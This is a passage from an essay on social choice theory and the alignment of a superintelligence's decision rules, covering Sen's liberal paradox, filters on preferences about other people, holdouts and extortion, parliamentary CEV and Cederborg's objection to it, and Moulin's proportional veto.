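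Even a well-separated person depends on what lies outside their boundary. Nozick considers someone who can't leave their land without trespassing because an enemy has bought everything around it. He says a theory of rights can't rely on the victim having a helicopter to get out. Somebody who refused all of the superintelligence's projects could end up in the same position, with their boundary intact but the AI in control of everything beyond it.

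## Sen's liberal paradox and preferences about other people's lives

Veto rights over people's own affairs can rule out a change that everyone prefers, even if everyone agrees on which affairs belong to whom. Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) with an example about a single book, and economists call the result the liberal paradox. The paradox arises because people care about how others live.

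### One book and two readers

The book is *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that British publishers didn't dare to print in full until 1960. There is one copy and two possible readers, a prude and a lewd person. Either the prude reads it (a), the lewd person reads it (b), or nobody does (c).

The prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but would rather read it in disgust than let the lewd person enjoy it, and so ranks the outcomes c, a, b. The lewd person would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy seeing the prude read it even more, and so ranks them a, b, c.

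Suppose an AI is instructed to let each person decide what to read, and never to choose an outcome if everyone prefers another available one.

- Outcomes b and c differ only in whether the lewd person reads. The lewd person prefers b, so the AI must rank b above c.
- Outcomes c and a differ only in whether the prude reads. The prude prefers c, so the AI must rank c above a.
- Both people prefer a to b, so the AI must rank a above b.

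The ranking is circular, so every choice breaks an instruction. Outcome a forces the prude to read the book, c stops the lewd person from reading it, and both of them prefer a to b.

Sen's theorem covers every rule that accepts all possible rankings, follows unanimous preferences, and gives at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes each. Suppose Ann has the final say between w and x, and Ben between y and z. From best to worst, Ann ranks the outcomes z, w, x, y, and Ben ranks them x, y, z, w. The rule must put w above x because Ann does, and y above z because Ben does. It must also put x above y and z above w because both of them do, which completes a cycle. The book example covers the case where the two pairs share one outcome. If the pairs are identical, Ann's and Ben's rights conflict whenever the two disagree.

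The conflict can remain when other people are included. If a unanimous preference requires everyone to prefer a to b, one stranger who doesn't care about the book removes the conflict. But a change can be a Pareto improvement even if some people are indifferent to it, so under the Pareto condition the conflict remains with 8.3 billion such strangers.

The conflict also arises only if the AI treats a unanimous wish as an instruction. An AI that merely needs unanimous permission to act can leave things as they are, but then who reads the book depends on where it starts. If it starts on a library shelf, the prude objects to any loan and it stays there. If the lewd person already has it, both will agree to pass it to the prude.

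### Waiving a right

The philosopher Allan Gibbard found in 1974 that rights can conflict even without a unanimity condition. Suppose Ann and Ben each own a white shirt and a blue one. Ann wants the colours they wear to match, and Ben wants them to differ. Ben would rather change his shirt whenever they match, and Ann would rather change hers whenever they differ, so when each has the final say over their own shirt, all four combinations go against somebody's right. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, identifies this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't.

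Gibbard could remove that conflict by protecting only unconditional preferences, such as Ann's wish to wear white whatever Ben wears. The conflict with unanimity remains. Suppose Ann wants her house blue rather than red, and Ben wants his green rather than yellow. They hate each other, and each cares most about making the other live with the other's less preferred colour. If each chooses the colour of their own house, the houses will be blue and green, though both people would prefer red and yellow.

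*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the two readers' choices in the book example aren't independent, since at most one of them can read the single copy. The painting example also avoids this problem. Ann and Ben can each paint as they like, yet the paradox still arises.

Gibbard's solution was to let a person's right lapse in any case where using it would lead, through other people's rights and unanimous wishes, to an outcome that person likes no better than the one they were avoiding. The prude would use a right to get from a to c, but the lewd person would then use a right to get from c to b, which the prude likes even less than a. The prude's right therefore lapses, and the AI chooses a. *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (Karni, 1976) describes Gibbard's version of rights as consistent with the Pareto principle and Sen's other conditions.

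The trouble is that the rule infers the waiver from people's rankings without asking them. In another of Gibbard's examples with the same structure, Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would settle for the judge, who wants whatever she wants. Edwin prefers to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Under Gibbard's rule, Edwin's right to stay single lapses. He might well propose to her, but if an AI registered the marriage because of how he ranked the outcomes, it would be forcing him to marry.

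### A contract between the readers

The two readers could openly agree to waive their rights. The prude would promise to read the book, and in return the lewd person would promise not to read it. Both prefer this outcome to b, so both have a reason to agree.

But once the lewd person has given up the book, the prude would rather not open it. That produces c, the prude's favourite outcome and the lewd person's least favourite. The lewd person can foresee this and won't sign unless somebody checks that the prude is reading. Sen objected that enforcing such contracts would mean policing people's private lives, and that this would threaten liberty more than the problem it solves. A superintelligence could make the checking easy and reliable, but it would still have to watch someone read at home.

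Sen also doubted that the two would necessarily want to sign. A person can be pleased by what someone else reads and still think it wrong to bargain over it. In *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003) likewise deny that one scheme for trading rights deserves to be called a libertarian solution.

The AI might get the same result without a contract by offering the book to the prude first. If accepting it means reading it, the prude accepts, because refusing would let the lewd person have it. If the AI offers it to the lewd person first, the lewd person reads it. The AI therefore decides the outcome by choosing whom to ask first. With the painted houses, the order of asking doesn't help. Even if Ann paints her house red, Ben still prefers green to yellow, so he paints his house green.

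### Rights as limits on the options

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that Sen was wrong to use rights to rank outcomes, because rights remove options before any ranking starts. If you have a right to choose where to live and you choose Massachusetts, society should not rank outcomes in which you live in New York. In Sen's book example, the prude declines to read the book and the lewd person reads it. That leaves only outcome b, so no cycle can form.

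The economist M. J. Farrell made a similar point, which Gotoh and colleagues quote. He argued that when two outcomes differ only in a private matter, a liberal would say that society has no choice to make between them, rather than give someone the final say in that choice. But he conceded that people would have to settle what counts as private through political argument, perhaps on a large scale.

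This approach gives an AI consistent instructions, but only by dropping the unanimity rule wherever someone has a right. The prude and the lewd person still both prefer a to b, and an AI built this way would have to refuse them unless they were free to make a contract.

### Rights as permitted moves

An example in *Individual Rights Revisited* (Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, 1992) shows what is wrong with defining rights by outcomes. Each person again has a white shirt and a blue one, and their preferences match Ann's and Ben's.

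| Rank | Ann's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Both white | Ann white, Ben blue |
| Second | Both blue | Ann blue, Ben white |
| Third | Ann white, Ben blue | Both white |
| Worst | Ann blue, Ben white | Both blue |

Neither knows what the other wants, so each picks the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad. For both of them, the worst result of wearing white is their third choice and the worst result of wearing blue is their last, so both wear white.

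Given that Ann wore a white shirt, Ben would have preferred to wear a blue one. The two outcomes differ only in Ben's shirt, so on Sen's definition society has violated Ben's right. But Ben chose freely and nobody interfered. Gaertner and colleagues concluded that a right consists of moves a person may make and moves that others may not make against them. If everyone makes only permitted moves, nobody has violated a right, whatever the outcome.

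Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, object to treating private matters as choices for a social planner. A right to choose one's religion or clothes is a right to decide for oneself. This matters for an AI that acts on predicted wishes. If it laid out exactly the shirt Ben would have chosen, and gave him no other, it would satisfy his preference but take away his right.

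One weakness of the definition is that the paradox returns under it, because Ann and Ben make only permitted moves when they paint their houses blue and green. Gotoh and colleagues cite two papers that prove more general versions.

Someone also has to decide which moves to permit. Such sets of moves are called game forms, and Sen replied in 1992 that "we must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'". Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a smoker and a non-smoker who share a public space. One of them has to give way, as with Rae's factory chimney, and the definition doesn't determine which.

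Pattanaik and Xu add that a list of moves may leave out motives. An employer may dismiss a Muslim worker for many reasons, but not for being Muslim, and the dismissal looks the same either way. An AI that could identify the employer's motive would protect the worker's right better than a court can.

Redefining freedom doesn't remove the conflict either. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican view on which people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily. This view is especially relevant to life under a superintelligence, but *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* argues that it leads to a version of Sen's paradox.

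### Ignoring preferences about other people

The economist Julian Blau proved in 1975 that the paradox can arise only if people have nosy preferences, meaning preferences about other people's personal matters. The book example shows how strong they have to be. The prude ranks the two outcomes of their own decision whether to read, c and a, first and second, but ranks the two outcomes of the lewd person's decision, c and b, first and last. So the prude cares more about whether the lewd person reads the book than about reading it personally. The lewd person is just as nosy, ranking the outcomes of their own decision, b and c, second and last, and those of the prude's decision, a and c, first and last.

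An AI that ignored preferences about other people's lives would consider only that the prude doesn't want to read the book and the lewd person does. On that basis, outcome b, in which only the lewd person reads it, suits both of them, and the circle disappears. But both people prefer a, in which only the prude reads it, to b, so the AI avoids the paradox by overruling a preference they share.

Philosophers and economists have proposed several filters of this kind. In a 1977 essay, John Harsanyi proposed excluding antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He argued that we should give weight to people's wishes out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill to one person can't require helping that person to hurt another. This filter excludes the nosy preferences in the painted houses example, which come from hatred. It may not exclude those in the book example, because the prude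 could sincerely think that the novel corrupts its readers, and the lewd person could think that it would do the prude good.

Ronald Dworkin's filter would exclude more preferences. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) he distinguished personal preferences about one's own goods and opportunities from external preferences about other people's. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some non-swimmers support the pool because they admire athletes. Counting their support gives the swimmers' interests extra weight, which Dworkin considered a form of double counting. He thought no ordinary vote could separate the two kinds of preference, so people need rights to protect them from the external kind. A superintelligence that understood each voter's reasons might be able to separate them.

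Robert Goodin, in the 1986 essay *Laundering Preferences*, defended filtering more generally. People often have wishes they would not want anyone to act on, and a filter can respect that judgement. This is the least paternalistic justification, but it covers only people who disown their nosy preferences. Someone like the man in Cederborg's example who wants the AI to punish heretics might be proud of such preferences.

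### Parents, congregations and animals

Some preferences about other people's lives seem too important to ignore. A mother may want her six-year-old vaccinated even though the child hates needles. Her wish concerns someone else's body, so a filter that removed every external preference would leave the decision to the child. The designers could make an exception for parents, but they would then have to decide whether it also covers the parents of a fifteen-year-old who wants to leave the family's religion.

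Religious practice often needs other people. In Orthodox Judaism, some prayers require ten adult men. If a village has exactly ten and one loses his faith and stops coming, the other nine can no longer say those prayers. Their wish for him to attend concerns his life but also their own way of life, which the limited veto is supposed to protect. If the AI counts their loss, nine people can hold a tenth to a faith he has given up. If it doesn't, it treats the end of their shared worship as something they have no say in. The AI might find another man who would like to move to the village, but that won't always be possible.

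Pattanaik and Xu list being a vegetarian or not among the choices that belong to private life. An animal-rights advocate would disagree, because animals are killed for meat. Wanting to stop a neighbour from eating meat is meddling if animals don't count as victims, but no nosier than wanting to stop an assault if they do. Similarly, a slaveholder could have called an abolitionist meddlesome by denying that enslaved people had any claim of their own. So nosy preferences can't be filtered out until someone has decided whose interests count.

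### Sen's theorem in AI alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Mishra concluded that no democratic version of RLHF can always respect the private preferences of more than one person, and recommended building AI systems for specific groups.

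Mishra's example doesn't show the conflict between individual rights and unanimity. Two people compare three answers: that a political party is fascist (1), that it isn't (2), and that its agenda is complicated (3). One ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. The rights Mishra assigns put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and the only preference both people share is also for 3 over 1. The AI can therefore choose answer 2 without breaking any condition. The conditions would produce a cycle if the second person ranked the answers 1, 2, 3, but Mishra describes someone who wants to deny that the party is fascist.

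Sen's theorem holds without the example, but it shows only that his conditions conflict for some sets of preferences. Mishra infers from it that any AI trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, which doesn't follow. Sen's rights also concern only private matters, and an answer that one model gives to everybody is a shared matter.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under ideal conditions, the standard method of training an AI on people's preferences ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. If the prude and the lewd person were the only judges, a would score 75%, c 50% and b 25%, so the AI would learn to give the book to the prude. The score gives the lewd person's wish about the prude's reading the same weight as the prude's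 own.

Personal models can avoid Sen's paradox when people care only about the answers they receive themselves. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, calls personalisation "a genuine Pareto improvement", since people with unusual tastes get better answers and nobody else gets worse ones. That is right for matters such as tone and technical detail. But some people care what an AI tells their neighbours about religion or abortion, and by their own standards they may be worse off when it tells each neighbour what that neighbour prefers. Gârbacea would combine personal models with safety limits that apply to everyone. Somebody must then decide which preferences the limits should reflect, and some of those preferences will be about other people.

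Sen's theorem has also come up in work on explaining AI predictions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of a model's inputs by importance can have three desirable properties at once when the inputs are closely correlated, and suggests that Sen's theorem may be a close analogue.

### Why knowing everyone's preferences doesn't help

The proof already assumes that everyone's preferences are known exactly, so a superintelligence with that knowledge would still face the paradox. The prude and the lewd person report their rankings truthfully, and the AI makes no mistakes about them. It can't satisfy both instructions because applying them to these rankings gives three comparisons that can't all hold.

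Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. It assumes that a voting system can't compare the strength of different people's preferences. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) notes that an AI might be able to make that comparison, but that in other cases no satisfactory trade-off may exist, however much the AI knows.

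Taking strength of preference into account doesn't remove Sen's conflict. Suppose the prude values c at 0, a at −3 and b at −5, and the lewd person values c at 0, b at +4 and a at +6. The totals are +3 for a, −1 for b and 0 for c, so an AI that maximises the total would make the prude read. If the prude hated the book much more, with a at −10 and b at −12, the AI would choose c and keep the book from the lewd person. It would never choose b, the result of leaving each person alone, because both people prefer a to b, so a always has a higher total.

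The Pareto condition by itself doesn't settle the choice either. It excludes b but leaves a and c, because one reader prefers a and the other prefers c. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that picking among such options requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision. It follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so learning more wouldn't supply one.

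The philosopher Hun Chung has extended Sen's theorem to people who describe the same events differently. The prude might see b as an act of corruption, for example, while the lewd person sees it as a quiet evening. Perhaps the two only seem to conflict because of this difference, but according to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle.

Extrapolation could remove the conflict if the prude, after thinking longer, stopped minding what the lewd person reads. But reflection can also make people more concerned about others' lives, as when they come to oppose slavery or factory farming. An AI that assumed reflection always makes people less nosy would build a liberal conclusion into its method.

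It might also help to know whether people want their wishes about others to count. Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on the rule for combining preferences than on people respecting one another's private choices, and in a later paper he showed how this could end the paradox. If the lewd person would love to see the prude read the book but doesn't want the AI to act on that wish, the AI no longer has a unanimous preference to follow and can let the lewd person have the book. One such person is enough, even among billions, because unanimity requires everyone.

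## Holdouts, extortion and malicious objectors

The two readers in Sen's example want what they say they want, and neither uses a right to pressure the other. People with the power to refuse may have other motives. Suppose the other nine people want proposal B and H refuses. H may not mind the noise much but hope for a large payment. H may have threatened to poison the village well unless the others pay. Or H may hate the others and want them to have nothing good.

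A rule that only counts objections lets a holdout, an extortionist or a malicious objector block a proposal, but the three need different treatment. A holdout withholds consent in order to be paid more for it, so a good enough offer ends the objection. An extortionist threatens harm in order to be paid, and paying invites more threats. A malicious objector sincerely wants others to suffer, so only that suffering would satisfy them.

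### What H can charge for consent

The amount H can demand for agreeing to B depends on what the AI does if H refuses. B is worth 4 to each of the other nine people. If the AI would otherwise do nothing, they would pay up to 36 in total for H's consent. If it would otherwise carry out C, they would get 3 each anyway, so they would pay at most 9 in total to get B instead. In that case H would give up a gain of 1 from C, and so would need at least 2 to agree.

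| If H refuses B | Least H needs | Most the others would pay | Where H ends up under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does nothing | 1 | 36 | 0 to 35 |
| The AI carries out C | 2 | 9 | 1 to 8 |

Under the unanimity rule, H can threaten to block C as well. If the others believe the threat, the most H can charge rises to 36 again. Under the Pareto condition, the AI can carry out C without asking, because C leaves nobody worse off, so H can't charge more than 9.

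A single holdout mostly affects how the gains are divided, but several holdouts can prevent there being any gains. Suppose a railway is worth 150 and has to cross 100 plots, each worth 1 to its owner. If every owner asks for 1.60, the total is 160, which is more than the railway is worth, so nobody builds it. Each demand is modest, and each owner may expect the other 99 to settle for less.

Some objectors also stay hidden. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) analyses a case in which each opponent would lose something by vetoing a proposal, but more if it passed. In a stable outcome exactly one opponent vetoes, and the others keep quiet because one veto is enough. Suppose one member of N vetoes proposal A. M, which gains 60 from A, might pay that person 30 and expect to keep 30. A second member of N would then object, then the third, and M would have to pay 90 in total. An AI that knew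 everyone's wishes would foresee these further objections.

### Why voluntary funding fails in large groups

People can also understate how much they want something, which is a problem for an AI that relies on what they tell it. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered a proposal that needs everyone's agreement, where only each person knows what it is worth to them. They proved that, under very mild conditions, if these valuations are independent, the chance of approving a worthwhile proposal falls towards zero as the number of people grows. This contradicts the Coase theorem, the claim that people who can bargain freely will reach the efficient outcome.

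Suppose a flood barrier would cost 15 per resident, and each resident is equally likely to value it at 10 or 30. The average value is 20, so a large town should build it. But nobody has to pay more than the barrier is worth to them, so the town can charge at most 10 to residents who say they value it at 10. Residents who value it at 30 could also say 10, pay 10 and gain 20. They will tell the truth only if that leaves them at least as well off, so the town can't charge them more than 10 either.

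Each resident who says 10 therefore brings in 10 but forces the town to give up 20 from someone else, a net loss of 10. If x is the share of residents who say 30, the barrier covers its cost when

30x − 10(1 − x) ≥ 15,

which means that x must be at least 62.5%, averaged over the occasions when the town builds. Only about half of the residents will say 30, and in a large town the share hardly ever strays far from half. With ten residents, the barrier is worth building 95% of the time, but the best possible scheme builds it only 49% of the time. With 100 residents the figure is about 1.6%, and with 1,000 it is less than one in a trillion.

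*Strength in Numbers* (2021) states that, in general, no scheme can at once provide a shared good exactly when it is worth its cost, make honesty everyone's best policy, leave nobody worse off and cover its costs on average.

According to *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026), Mailath and Postlewaite's result and a similar one by Rob (1989) hold only under certain conditions on the cost per person and the spread of valuations. If the barrier cost 9 per resident, everyone could pay 9 and the town could build it. If neighbours tend to have similar valuations, the town can check one person's answer against another's. If the town can keep out people who don't pay, as it can with a swimming pool, most people who want the good will pay for it. But everyone benefits from the end of a pandemic, whether they paid or not.

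If a superintelligence could see people's valuations, it would not need to reward people for reporting them honestly. It could charge 9 to residents who value the barrier at 10 and 21 to those who value it at 30. If the town were evenly split between the two groups, these charges would cover the cost and everyone would gain. The people who wanted the barrier most would pay the most, and some people would object to an AI reading their minds to set their bills.

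A resident can still admit that the barrier is worth 30 and refuse to pay more than 1, which stops any project that needs unanimous consent. The AI could make each person one final offer. If H knew that refusing 1.10 would end the plan for B, H would gain nothing by holding out. But the AI would have to be willing to drop B, and its offer would leave nearly all the gains with the other nine. Nozick objected to paying people only enough to cover their losses for the same reason.

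### Compulsory purchase and binding votes

Governments face holdouts when they need land from many owners to build a road. Private developers sometimes avoid holdouts by hiding their plans, as the Disney company did in the 1960s when it bought thousands of acres for its Florida resort through companies with unrelated names. An AI that has to announce its proposals can't hide its plans this way.

Most governments can instead buy land by force, a power that American law calls eminent domain. The owner cannot refuse but receives compensation, usually the market price. In the ten-person example, B could go ahead once H had received 1. But the market price can be far below what the owner loses. If N's plots would sell for 5 each, M could take them for 15 in total and gain 45 from A, although N would lose 75 more than it received. A superintelligence that knew how much N valued the land could set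 the price at 90, and M would drop the plan.

The public benefit may also fail to appear. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a private redevelopment. The developer never built it, and the land stood empty for years.

Lenders to governments can hold out too. When a government can't repay its debts, it usually asks its creditors to accept less, and each does best by demanding full payment while the others give way. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, holders of about 93% of the debt eventually accepted new bonds worth much less. A few hedge funds refused and sued in New York, where a court stopped Argentina from paying the other creditors until it paid the funds. In 2016 the funds settled for billions of dollars.

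Many government bonds now include a clause that lets a large majority of creditors bind the rest. In the version that became standard after 2014, holders of 75% of the debt can do this across all of a country's bonds at once, provided every creditor is offered the same terms. *Bargaining collectively* (Bond and Eraslan 2005) studies negotiations of this type, in which a proposal must treat all members of a group equally and the group's vote binds every member. Its other examples are a troubled company's bondholders and shareholder votes on executive pay.

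In the ten-person example, a 75% threshold passes B and blocks A, as Wicksell's threshold did, and H can no longer demand payment for consenting. For creditors, the requirement of equal terms matters as much as the threshold, because it stops a majority from imposing a loss that it doesn't share. B gives everyone the same machine, but only H has to live with the noise. An AI copying the bond clause would therefore have to compare how people end up, and have the others compensate H.

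### Threats

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish threats from trade. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat a large number of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she would use for things he thinks are worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved.

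That comparison doesn't separate extortion from holding out. If H didn't exist, the other nine would have B for nothing, so H's refusal also leaves them worse off than they would be without H. But H wants payment for giving up a quiet home that belongs to H, while Alice wants payment for not doing something she has no right to do. An AI therefore needs a view of people's rights to recognise a threat, as it does for the limited veto.

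Threats can do great damage even if people rarely carry them out. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good ones, and some bad things may take fewer resources to produce. If a given amount of resources can do ten times as much harm as good, using 5% of the world's resources to carry out threats would cancel more than half of the good done with the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the best moral views may be the least willing to make threats. Those people could then lose most of what they have through extortion, even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the subject closely, and that little public work exists because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

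A superintelligence could prevent most ordinary extortion, for example by guarding the village well. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. Under a unanimity rule, an extortionist could veto the law against extortion. The limited veto avoids this because the law has no self-regarding effect on the extortionist.

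In 2018 the researcher Tobias Baumann suggested a way to reduce the harm done when threats are carried out. Bob could have his AI representative treat some harmless event, such as someone making a metal sphere of an exact size, as just as bad as the thing he fears. Alice could then threaten to make the sphere. If the threat failed and she carried it out, no animal would suffer. This works only if Alice believes that Bob's representative really treats the sphere as that bad, and it does nothing to stop her from making threats.

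### The parliamentary version of CEV

A person can also get this kind of leverage from the bargaining rules, without making a threat. This happens in a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) that borrows an idea about moral uncertainty.

In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) considered a person who doesn't know which moral theory is true. The person imagines a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and acts on what the delegates decide by bargaining and voting. The delegates believe that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of being chosen, which stops a theory with 51% of the delegates from deciding everything. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, which avoids the drawbacks of leaving decisions to chance. Someone who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism might then live mostly for themselves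 but give some money to research on preventing human extinction.

Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They prefer a real lottery, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, and they too argue that this resists the tyranny of the majority.

In parliamentary CEV, the delegates represent people's extrapolated wishes instead of moral theories. If the delegates fail to agree, each expects a random person's wishes to decide the outcome. People can use their influence on what matters most to them, which Arbital presents as an advantage. A small group that cares strongly about animals could protect them, since most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence existed.

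In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg shows that the same arrangement rewards cruelty. Suppose a small group of fanatics sincerely wants the AI to hurt everyone else as much as possible, because they believe heretics deserve it. The heretics' delegates think there is a small chance that the fanatics will get their way, and an AI using all its ability to hurt people could do something almost unimaginably bad. So they will vote for a lesser punishment if the fanatics agree to do the same. That punishment can be horrific, as long as the AI could think of something far worse.

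Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital. Suppose 1% of people want to create hell for everyone but themselves, the rest want heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty future is worth 0, the random draw is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

to everyone else. They would rather have nothing than face the draw, so the malicious 1% can demand the whole future. Yudkowsky calls this more than enough reason not to use a random draw as the starting point for bargaining.

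The table gives the value of the draw to everyone else for other numbers.

| Malicious share of people | Hell as bad as heaven is good | Hell 100 times as bad | Hell 10,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.9899 | −0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.899 | −9.001 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −0.01 | −99.01 |

If 0.1% of people are malicious and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the others would give up about a tenth of heaven's value to avoid the draw. If hell is 10,000 times as bad, they would accept an outcome nine times as bad as heaven is good to avoid it. If the same 0.1% were merely selfish and would leave the others with nothing, the others would give up only a thousandth of heaven's value.

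The result depends on two unknown numbers. Critics of the argument think that true fanatics are very rare, and that most would stop wanting to torture anyone if they understood more. They also suggest that minds designed for happiness might be able to feel about as much joy as suffering, which would put the world in the first column. Cederborg replies that, in any population, the rule favours whoever most wants to hurt others. If someone wants to see others punished but would give up that wish in return for extra resources, they can get more resources the more hateful they are.

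A draw can also give people leverage without any malice, when the plan they favour would badly hurt others. In the ten-person example, M would choose A, N would choose B and H would choose C. The draw is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5 to each member of M, and 0.6 × (−30) + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = −16.5 to each member of N. M would agree to B only if each member of N paid M at least 7. Paying 7 would leave each member of N at −3, which is still better for them than the draw.

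Bostrom's original parliament was less exposed to this problem because the moral theories that a person finds plausible rarely aim to make one another's goals fail, whereas among billions of people some do want others to suffer. If delegates were no longer told that a random draw settles each vote, the fanatics would lose their advantage, but a solid 51% could again ignore everyone else.

### Cederborg's filter

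Cederborg's solution is a modified version in which the AI ignores a preference about Steve, or anyone else, unless it amounts to concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The fanatics' wish to hurt heretics would then be excluded before the bargaining began, so the heretics would have nothing to fear from the draw and no reason to accept a lesser punishment. With Yudkowsky's numbers, the draw would be worth at least 0.99 to everyone else. Harsanyi also wanted to exclude malicious preferences, but Cederborg lets Steve approve some of them, as a boxer might approve an opponent's wish to hit him.

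The filter gives Steve less power than a veto would. He can stop the AI from acting on other people's hostility towards him, but he can't block a project in order to be paid. H couldn't use the filter to demand 36 for accepting B.

Cederborg presents this as a necessary condition for a safe design but doesn't claim it is sufficient. One gap is that people can be cruel out of sincere concern for their victims. Inquisitors believed they were saving heretics' souls, so their wishes could count as concern for the heretics' well-being. The AI could use Steve's own idea of his well-being instead, but then it would also ignore a friend's wish to stop him drinking himself to death, unless Steve would approve of that wish.

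The filter also misses harm that nobody intends. M wants A for the land, and its wish isn't about N, so the filter lets it through and N still faces a draw worth −16.5. In a world with a superintelligence, far more people may be in the way of somebody's plans than are hated by somebody.

Another gap in Cederborg's rule is that it protects only members of the group whose wishes the AI consults. If the AI consults only living humans, a person who sincerely wanted to make animals or newly created digital minds suffer could still bring that wish to the parliament. Everyone who cared about those beings would have to make concessions, as Bob does with Alice.

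The filter may also exclude wishes that most people think reasonable. A widow may want the AI to imprison her husband's murderer against his will. The AI could still stop him from killing again, since other people's wish to stay alive is about themselves. But it couldn't count her belief that he deserves punishment. People who think justice requires punishment would see this as a serious loss, yet it is hard to write a rule that allows her wish and excludes the fanatics'.

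### Defaults that threats cannot move

Extortion and the random draw both work through the default, because people make concessions to avoid what will happen if they don't agree. One person can worsen some defaults more easily than others.

| Default | How a person could make it worse for others |
|---|---|
| Whatever people would do to one another without a deal | By preparing to harm them |
| A random person's wishes | By sincerely wanting to harm them |
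| The AI does nothing | By using their own means, but not the AI's |
| The world without the AI, estimated as of a fixed past date | They couldn't, unless they had prepared before that date |
| A guaranteed share of resources for each person | By using their own share to create suffering |

The estimated world without the AI gives the strongest protection against new threats, because nothing anyone does after the chosen date can affect it. But it also preserves any power people already had to harm others. A government whose missiles could have destroyed its neighbours would still have them in the estimate, and its neighbours might have to make concessions in return for safety that the superintelligence could have given them without any. The AI could leave such weapons out of the estimate, but it would then be correcting for injustice, and people would disagree about what else to correct.

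Guaranteed shares do better, because each person keeps what they need whatever the others want. But 1% of the resources might belong to people who use them to create miserable minds, and this might do 100 times as much harm as the same resources could do good. For everyone who cares about those minds, the harm would then slightly outweigh the good done with the other 99% (0.99 − 1 = −0.01). To prevent this, the guarantee would have to forbid people from using their own shares for cruelty.

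A fixed default doesn't stop a malicious objector who has a veto. If H's only aim is to deny the others anything good, H can block B and be content with nothing happening. The unanimity rule would allow this under any default that H prefers to B. The AI can solve this problem by ignoring H's malice and considering only how much the noise harms H.

Suppose both remedies apply in the ten-person example, so that the default is that the AI does nothing, nobody may carry out threats, and the AI ignores ill will. Under the Pareto condition, A still fails and H can still charge up to 9 for B. A fails only because the default leaves N's members on their land, not because the AI ignores ill will.

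## Vetoes in proportion to a group's size

A proportional veto lets a group block a share of the options equal to its share of the population. It lies between unanimity, under which one greedy or malicious person can block everything, and majority rule, under which a minority of 49% can block nothing. If 1% of people hated whatever was best for everyone else, they could rule out the best 1% of the options, but they couldn't threaten to block everything unless the others gave in. In the ten-person example, H couldn't charge the others for consent, because the list of options is too short for one person in ten to block any of them.

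### Moulin's rule

The idea grew out of a procedure for small groups that the economist Dennis Mueller published in 1978. Each member makes one proposal, and the status quo is added to the list. The members then take turns striking out the remaining proposal they like least. With ten members, there are eleven proposals and ten strikes, so one proposal survives, and no member ranks it last among the eleven. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, point out the drawbacks that the order of turns affects the result and that there must be exactly one more option than there are people.

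The economist Hervé Moulin avoided both in 1981 by giving the blocking power to groups. With m options and n people, a group of s people can veto

⌈m × s/n⌉ − 1

options, which is the largest whole number below m × s/n. The group blocks an option if its members all prefer the same set of other options and have enough vetoes to strike out everything outside that set.

Ianovski and Kondratev give the example of 100 people choosing between a, b and c. Sixty rank them in the order a, b, c and forty in the order b, c, a. The forty have ⌈1.2⌉ − 1 = 1 veto, which they can use to block a. All 100 people prefer b to c, so they can block c. This leaves b, although most people rank a first.

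To block an option, the members of a group must agree on which options are better. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows why with an example in which one person ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. Each can block their own last choice. Each also prefers something to b, so if they did not have to agree on what was better, the two could jointly block b and nothing would be left. Under Moulin's rule b survives, because they disagree about what should replace it.

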